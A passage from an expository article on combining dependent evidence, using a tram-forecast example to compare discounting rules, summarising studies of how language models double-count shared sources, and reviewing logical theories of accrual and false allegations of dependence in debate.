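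Both results could come from a single tendency to give a text more influence when it is in four records than when it is in one. Some of the effect came from the extra headings and labels that four records need. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same layout and length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, but they were still in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons and clearly different from zero in 12.

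The results were less consistent for the invented products, again with the same layout in both versions:

| Change in the probability of the side's answer | One source wrongly split into four | Four sources wrongly merged into one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | −5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | −3.0 |

Splitting one source reduced its influence on Mistral-7B, and merging four sources increased their influence on Qwen3-8B. The figures are averages over two orders of the records, and an average can be much smaller than the effect in each order. For Qwen3-8B, merging the sources lowered the probability by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the other. The effect of a grouping error on a particular model is therefore hard to predict.

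Removing exact copies from a group loses nothing, but keeping only one item from each group can discard evidence. When Liu and colleagues included four different passages from one document in a single record, instead of one, the probability of the answer the passages supported rose by 3 to 30 points. The extra passages had the same origin as the first but contained additional facts.

The right groups also depend on the claim. Liu and colleagues point out that two articles can share a measurement that bears on one claim while each has its own evidence about another. Suppose two of the tram consultants used the same census projection but asked different builders for prices. Their reports belong in one group when the city judges how many people will use the line, and in separate groups when it judges what the line will cost.

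## Discounting dependent arguments before the sum

Once the city has put the three tram reports in one group, it knows not to count them at 27 to 1, but it still needs another figure. Bara points out that a record of where reports came from shows that they may depend on each other, but weighing them also requires assumptions about how strong the dependence is. Several rules can supply the figure, from the crudest, which needs only the groups, to exact ones that need probabilities a judge may have to guess.

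### Undercutting arguments come first

The judge should attach each undercutting argument to its target before discounting anything. The full pilot trams and the waived fares become a single entry worth 1 to 1.

An objection to a group of arguments may apply to one of them or to the cause they all share. If the city learns that one consultant was careless and ignores her report, the other two readings of the census projection are still worth 3.88 to 1. With the household survey included, the probability that the line meets its forecast falls only from about 50% to 49%. If instead the projection turns out to cover the wrong district, all three reports are worthless, and the survey alone takes the probability to 20%. A judge who used the plain sum and struck out only one report would still have 9 to 1 in favour, or 69% after the survey.

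Discounting first can also lose good evidence. If the judge keeps only one of the three reports in the group and later finds a flaw in it, no evidence from the group is left in the sum, even though the other two reports are sound.

### From the crudest rule to the exact one

The judge can **keep one argument per group**, counting one report at 3 to 1 and ignoring the other two. This is right for exact copies, but otherwise it discards whatever the other two add, such as each consultant's own fieldwork.

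A judge can cap the weight of each group of dependent arguments by adding up the weights in the group but stopping at a limit. For readings of a single projection, the natural limit is the projection's own strength, 4 to 1. A judge who doesn't know how strong the source is has to choose a limit more or less arbitrarily.

Liu and colleagues propose a version of this discounting for evidence given to language models. It removes exact copies from each group, keeps passages with different content, and gives the group one bounded contribution based on everything left in it. Another document from the same source can then change the total only by adding new content. They also prove that knowing the number and size of the groups is not enough, because which items are grouped together also matters. For example, if two staircase lights each have two switches, a judge who groups the four switch positions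 by light can tell from each group whether that light is on. If each group instead has one switch from each light, neither group shows whether either light is on, although there are still two groups of two.

To **scale by the effective number**, the judge divides the sum of the weights by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. This is the correction for double counting given earlier, and it is only approximate for reports like these. The three reports have a correlation of 0.59, so they count as 1.37 independent reports and give odds of 4.5 to 1.

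**Each argument can be weighed given those already heard.** This is exact, by the chain rule of probability. The first report is worth 3 to 1. The second is worth 3.88/3, or 1.29 to 1, to someone who has heard the first, and the third is worth 1.03 to 1 to someone who has heard both.

The judge can **model the shared cause and sum it out** by averaging over what the projection might show, as in the earlier calculation for a common source. This gives the same 3.99 to 1 as the chain rule but requires far fewer estimates. For ten yes-or-no reports in a fixed order, the chain rule can require 2,046 probabilities, because each report may depend on every pattern of earlier ones. The model of the projection requires only three: how often the projection is favourable if H is true, how often it is favourable if H is false, and how often a consultant misreads it.

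With the survey included, the rules give these results:

| Rule | What the judge must know about the group | Value of the three reports | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Nothing | 27 to 1 | 87% |
| Keep one | Which reports belong to it | 3 to 1 | 43% |
| Cap | Also how strong the projection is | 4 to 1 | 50% |
| Effective number | Also the correlation between errors | 4.5 to 1 | 53% |
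| Chain rule or exact model | Also how the reports arose | 3.99 to 1 | 50% |

The cap does well here because the consultants rarely misread the projection, so three agreeing reports are almost as good as the projection itself.

The rules differ more when the reports disagree. Suppose two are favourable and one is unfavourable. A favourable and an unfavourable reading of the same projection cancel exactly, because the pair is equally probable whichever way the projection points. The remaining favourable report is worth 3 to 1, so the plain sum happens to be correct. Scaling the sum by the effective number reduces it to about 1.7 to 1. Keeping one report gives 3 to 1 and a final probability of 43% if the judge keeps a favourable one, or 1 to 3 and 8% if the judge keeps the unfavourable one.

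### The corrected tram ledger

This is the city's list with the undercutting argument attached to its target and the dependent reports weighed in turn. It assumes that the pilot, the group of reports and the survey are independent of one another given the truth:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Odds on H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pilot trams, with fares waived | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
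| Report 1 | 3 | +4.8 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Report 2, given report 1 | 1.29 | +1.1 | 3.88 to 1 | 80% |
| Report 3, given reports 1 and 2 | 1.03 | +0.1 | 3.99 to 1 | 80% |
| Household survey | 1/4 | −6.0 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |

If the city had counted every report in full and overlooked the waiver, it would have reached 96%. The corrected list leaves the city where it started. The city would gain most by looking next for evidence that doesn't depend on the projection, since a fourth consultant reading the same projection would add less than the third.

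### When nobody knows how strong the dependence is

Engineers who combine measurements from several sensors often don't know how the errors are correlated. One method they use is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds up their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead. For two estimates with variances A and B, the combined variance V is

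$$\frac{1}{V}=\frac{\omega}{A}+\frac{1-\omega}{B},$$

where the judge chooses ω between 0 and 1. The true variance of the combined estimate can't exceed V, however the two errors are related, provided that A and B are correct. This follows from the fact that the square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares.

For a single quantity, using only the more precise estimate gives the smallest V, which amounts to keeping one argument. The method is more useful when estimates are good at different things. Suppose one report estimates weekday passengers with a variance of 1 and weekend passengers with a variance of 4, while another has variances of 4 and 1. Within each report, the two errors are unrelated, so either report alone estimates the total with a variance of 5. If the reports were independent, combining them would reduce this to 1.6. With equal weights,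 covariance intersection guarantees a variance of at most 3.2, whatever the correlation between the reports.

The corresponding rule for pros and cons would average the weights in a group. Three reports at 4.8 decibans each would together count as 4.8, and so would any other number of copies. But the guarantee doesn't hold here, because arguments that agree can together be worth less than one of them alone, as in the example of the five studies with a doubtful assumption.

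The cautious rule, which Thierry Denœux published in 2008, protects against repetition when combining belief functions, which let a judge give some support to H and some to not-H, and leave the rest uncommitted. If two reports each support H to degree 0.6, the usual rule treats them as independent and raises the support to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. The cautious rule leaves it at 0.6, because the second report may contain nothing new. Like covariance intersection, the cautious rule gives up information, so a judge who applied it to everything would gain nothing from a second household survey that agreed with the first, even if the two had no households in common.

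### What each rule costs

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how much accuracy several rules lose as dependence changes. A hidden fact is either 1 or 0, and the judge knows its prior probability (25%, 50% or 75%). Two sources each have a reading of the fact and issue three reports of that reading. Each report is right 65% of the time, so one report alone always favors the value it gives by 1.86 to 1.

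The correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right varies from 0 to 1. At 0, each source's reading is always right and each report misstates it 35% of the time, so the reports' errors are independent. At 1, the reports repeat the reading exactly, and the reading is wrong 35% of the time. In between, errors come from both the source and the reports. At 0.3, the source is right about 75% of the time and each report misstates its reading about 20% of the time.

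Summing over what each source might have read gives the exact value of three agreeing reports:

| Correlation | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | As a likelihood ratio | Added by the second | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for the effective number gives 1.88 and 1.36 at the two middle levels. These are slightly too high, as the formula's result was for the tram. If a source's reports split two to one, they count as exactly one report at every correlation below 1, for the same reason that two opposite readings of the projection cancel.

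Shao and colleagues then calculated the cost of each rule, defined as the average squared difference between its probability and the exact one:

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report in full | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only the first report from each source | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count the majority of each source's reports once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
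| Remove reports with identical wording | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |
| Count each report as one fifth | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |
| Use the exact model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The square root of the average squared error gives a typical error, so 0.0447 means being wrong by about 21 percentage points. Counting only the first report from each source is worse than not discounting at all when the correlation is 0 or 0.3, and better when it is 0.6 or 1. Counting the majority of each source's reports is better than counting the first at every correlation below 1, and equally good at 1, because when a source's reports are split, the first disagrees with the majority a third of the time. Someone who has to count each source once should therefore look at all its reports before deciding whether it counts for or against.

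Removing reports with identical wording works badly because it ignores their sources. It can delete independent reports that happen to use the same sentence and keep dependent ones that are worded differently. Counting each report as a fifth comes from a formula for discounting overlap, which Shao and colleagues adapted. Three agreeing reports then count as only 0.6 of one report, which is too low even when they are perfect copies.

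### Telling a model to count each source once

Shao and colleagues also gave these problems to language models, with all the probabilities needed to work out the exact answer. Each model answered every problem once as it stood and once with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the rest. These are the results at a correlation of 0, where ignoring the later reports wastes good evidence:

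| Model | Answers that matched the rule, out of 744 | Usual squared error | Squared error with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.0789 | 0.0648 |

Opus and Sol had been giving almost exactly the right probability. The instruction made them discard two thirds of the reports, and because they followed it perfectly, their answers contained the rule's full error. Luna followed the instruction least and was the only one of the four to improve, because its usual answers were too close to the prior probability and the instruction moved them partly away from it.

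A model that follows a rule exactly ends up with the rule's error, so following the rule helps only if the model's usual error is larger. If Luna had followed the rule exactly, its error would have fallen to 0.0441. It often departed from the rule, but on average its departures were toward the correct answer, so it kept part of the possible gain.

The same instruction raised Haiku's error by 0.0295 at a correlation of 0 and by 0.0066 at 0.3, but lowered it by 0.0095 at 0.6 and by 0.0302 at 1. Haiku followed the rule about equally often at correlations of 0 and 1. But without the instruction, it gave three perfect copies nearly three times the weight of one report, so there was a mistake to correct at a correlation of 1.

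A different note was much safer, with a largest average loss of 0.0002 for any of the four models at any correlation. It stated that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should count them neither too much nor too little. But the note helped less than the blunt rule where that rule helped Haiku most.

These models were given the correlation, which a real judge seldom knows. With the figures, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 problems. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. Perfect agreement is too much to expect without the figures, but the drop shows how much the exact method relies on them. When the figures are unavailable, Shao and colleagues recommend testing an instruction on cases with known answers, by comparing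 the model's squared errors with and without the instruction.

### Recognising a shared source and using it

Telling a model to group sources is more useful if the model wouldn't otherwise act on what it knows about them. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* using medical trials, which often produce several papers. For example, the STRIVE trial found that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and a later paper reanalysed the same trial. Another trial, ARISE, tested the drug independently.

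When asked directly which of two new papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. But when it had to combine the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats. In two further cases, it made the mistake in four out of five attempts. With trial identifiers and an instruction to combine papers by trial, it made no mistakes in five attempts at either case, and it still credited the independent trials. The same instruction had no effect on the small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, which made the mistake every time.

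The test covered few medical claims, and it recorded whether a model classified a paper as independent but not how much the paper changed the model's probability. A second paper on the same trial may also contain new details. Krishna and colleagues cite the *Cochrane Handbook*, a guide to reviewing medical research, which advises linking all reports of a study while keeping the useful information from each.

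Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, compared recognition and use across 13 models. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases, and the other in four of eight. Each model had to identify the source with the better record and, in a separate request, choose whom to believe. The researchers then swapped the two records to see how often the choice changed:

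| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Models also varied in how much they used independence, and a model that uses it in one task may ignore it in another. In scenarios that also varied the sources' records and the quality of their evidence, GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70 points when the reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one, while GPT-6 Sol's changed by less than 1. In a simpler comparison, where two speakers relayed either one observation or two, Sol's choices changed by 42 points.

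Zhang and colleagues then tried to change what three Qwen models relied on. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points. Arranging the facts in a ledger made no clear difference, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to the sources' records under any treatment, though the rule increased its response to independence from 36 to 58 points.

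The choices in these tests had no correct answer, so a larger effect isn't necessarily better. Opus and Sol responded strongly to the instruction to count each source once, and it made them worse. Tests of recognition and use can show whether a model notices the dependence and responds to it, but checking whether it responds by the right amount requires a comparison with the correct probability.

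### Combined reasons as a new unit

Researchers who study arguments in logic have a similar problem of how to combine several reasons for the same conclusion, which they call the accrual of reasons. Prakken proposed three principles of accrual in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*.

1. A combination can be weaker than its parts. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but some runners find hot rain pleasant. Similarly, two witnesses who agree may be weaker evidence than one if they belong to a group whose members back each other up more often when they are lying.
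2. A combination that applies replaces its parts. If the case against jogging loses when heat and rain are weighed together, the runner can't fall back on the rain alone.
3. Flawed reasons stay out. The judge first tests each reason separately, then combines the survivors and weighs them against the combined reasons on the other side.

In probability theory, the strength of a combination of arguments is the likelihood ratio of the whole group. The first principle is then the familiar warning that this ratio may not equal the product of the separate ones. Under the second, an advocate whose five favourable studies are together worth slightly less than one alone, because of a doubtful assumption, would not be able to withdraw four to get a better figure. The third gives a reason to deal with undercutting arguments first. Prakken shows that the alternative is awkward because every rule about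 what a witness proves in combination with others needs its own exception for the case where that witness is unreliable.

Testing reasons one at a time can miss shared flaws, though. If one consultant misread the projection because a column had the wrong label, the others probably misread it too. The judge has to ask what caused the flaw before counting the other reports.

Prakken's principles don't give the strength of a combination. He observes that it can't in general be calculated from the strengths of the parts, so someone has to determine it separately for each combination, and ten reasons have 1,013 combinations of two or more. His account is meant for everyday reasoning with rough estimates, and he allows that more precise knowledge might support a more sophisticated treatment. One such treatment is a model of the shared cause, which gives the strength of every combination from a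 few probabilities.

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), John Pollock rejected accrual, holding that two arguments for a conclusion can't justify it more than the stronger one does alone. Applied mechanically, this rule would count only one argument even when all of them were independent, so three independent reports worth 3 to 1 each would together be worth 3 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. But as Prakken explains, Pollock's approach allows a further argument based on the combination, such as "all three consultants agree". That argument can be stronger than any single report if there is reason to think the agreement is evidence for the conclusion. Requiring such a reason is sensible when evidence is dependent, because agreement among consultants who used the same projection adds little. Pollock also came to accept that several objections could together defeat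 an argument that none of them could defeat alone.

Verheij thinks that arguments accrue, and that a theory must allow arguments that lose separately to win together. Each tram report, at 3 to 1, loses to the household survey, at 4 to 1. Two independent reports would beat the survey at 9 to 1, but three readings of the same projection would reach only 3.99 to 1 and still lose.

### False allegations of dependence

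If judges discount dependent arguments, a debater can attack a strong case by falsely claiming that its arguments share a source. If the three tram reports are independent, persuading the city to keep only one produces the false merge that lowers the probability from 87% to 43%. This removes 9.5 decibans, more than the household survey removes with genuine evidence.

The danger is greatest with a rule that either counts the reports in full or keeps only one. A judge can instead give the allegation a probability and average over the two possibilities. Suppose that before seeing the results, the judge thought the consultants might have done nothing but read the same projection, and otherwise worked independently:

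| Probability that they only read the projection | Value of three favourable reports | Probability of H after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 to 1 | 87% |
| 1% | 25 to 1 | 86% |
| 10% | 15 to 1 | 79% |
| 50% | 6.1 to 1 | 60% |
| 100% | 3.99 to 1 | 50% |

Averaging limits the damage but doesn't remove it. A 10% suspicion that the reports share a projection almost halves their value, because if the line is going to fail, a shared projection is about ten times as likely as independent work to produce three favourable reports.

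A bare allegation of dependence therefore shouldn't make the judge any more suspicious. If a debater would allege dependence whether or not it existed, the allegation is no evidence of it. An allegation deserves weight if the debater names the shared cause and gives the judge something to check, as the official did by pointing to the census projection in the appendices. The debater should also explain how much of each argument would survive without that cause.

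Even a weak allegation that arguments share a source can waste an opponent's time. Making the allegation takes one turn, but showing that three reports have separate data may take three. Kovařík and Carey described similar stalling, in which one problem needs several fixes. Requiring debaters to list their sources when they present an argument would make replying quicker, though a dishonest debater could leave some out.

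Language models may be especially easy to mislead into treating independent arguments as dependent. Metales and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted far fewer claims when a note called the reports rewrites of one story, but a false note calling copies independent did not significantly increase acceptance by any of the four models. This asymmetry helps models reject false claims, but it can also lead them to reject true ones. The experimenters presented the notes as fact, so a model might be more sceptical of the same statement from an opponent in a debate.

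Refusing to discount dependent arguments would also reward dishonesty, because a debater could gain by submitting copies. Each extra copy of a 3 to 1 report adds 4.8 decibans to a plain sum, and a debater can write any number of copies. A false allegation of dependence, by contrast, can remove no more than the weight of the other side's real arguments.
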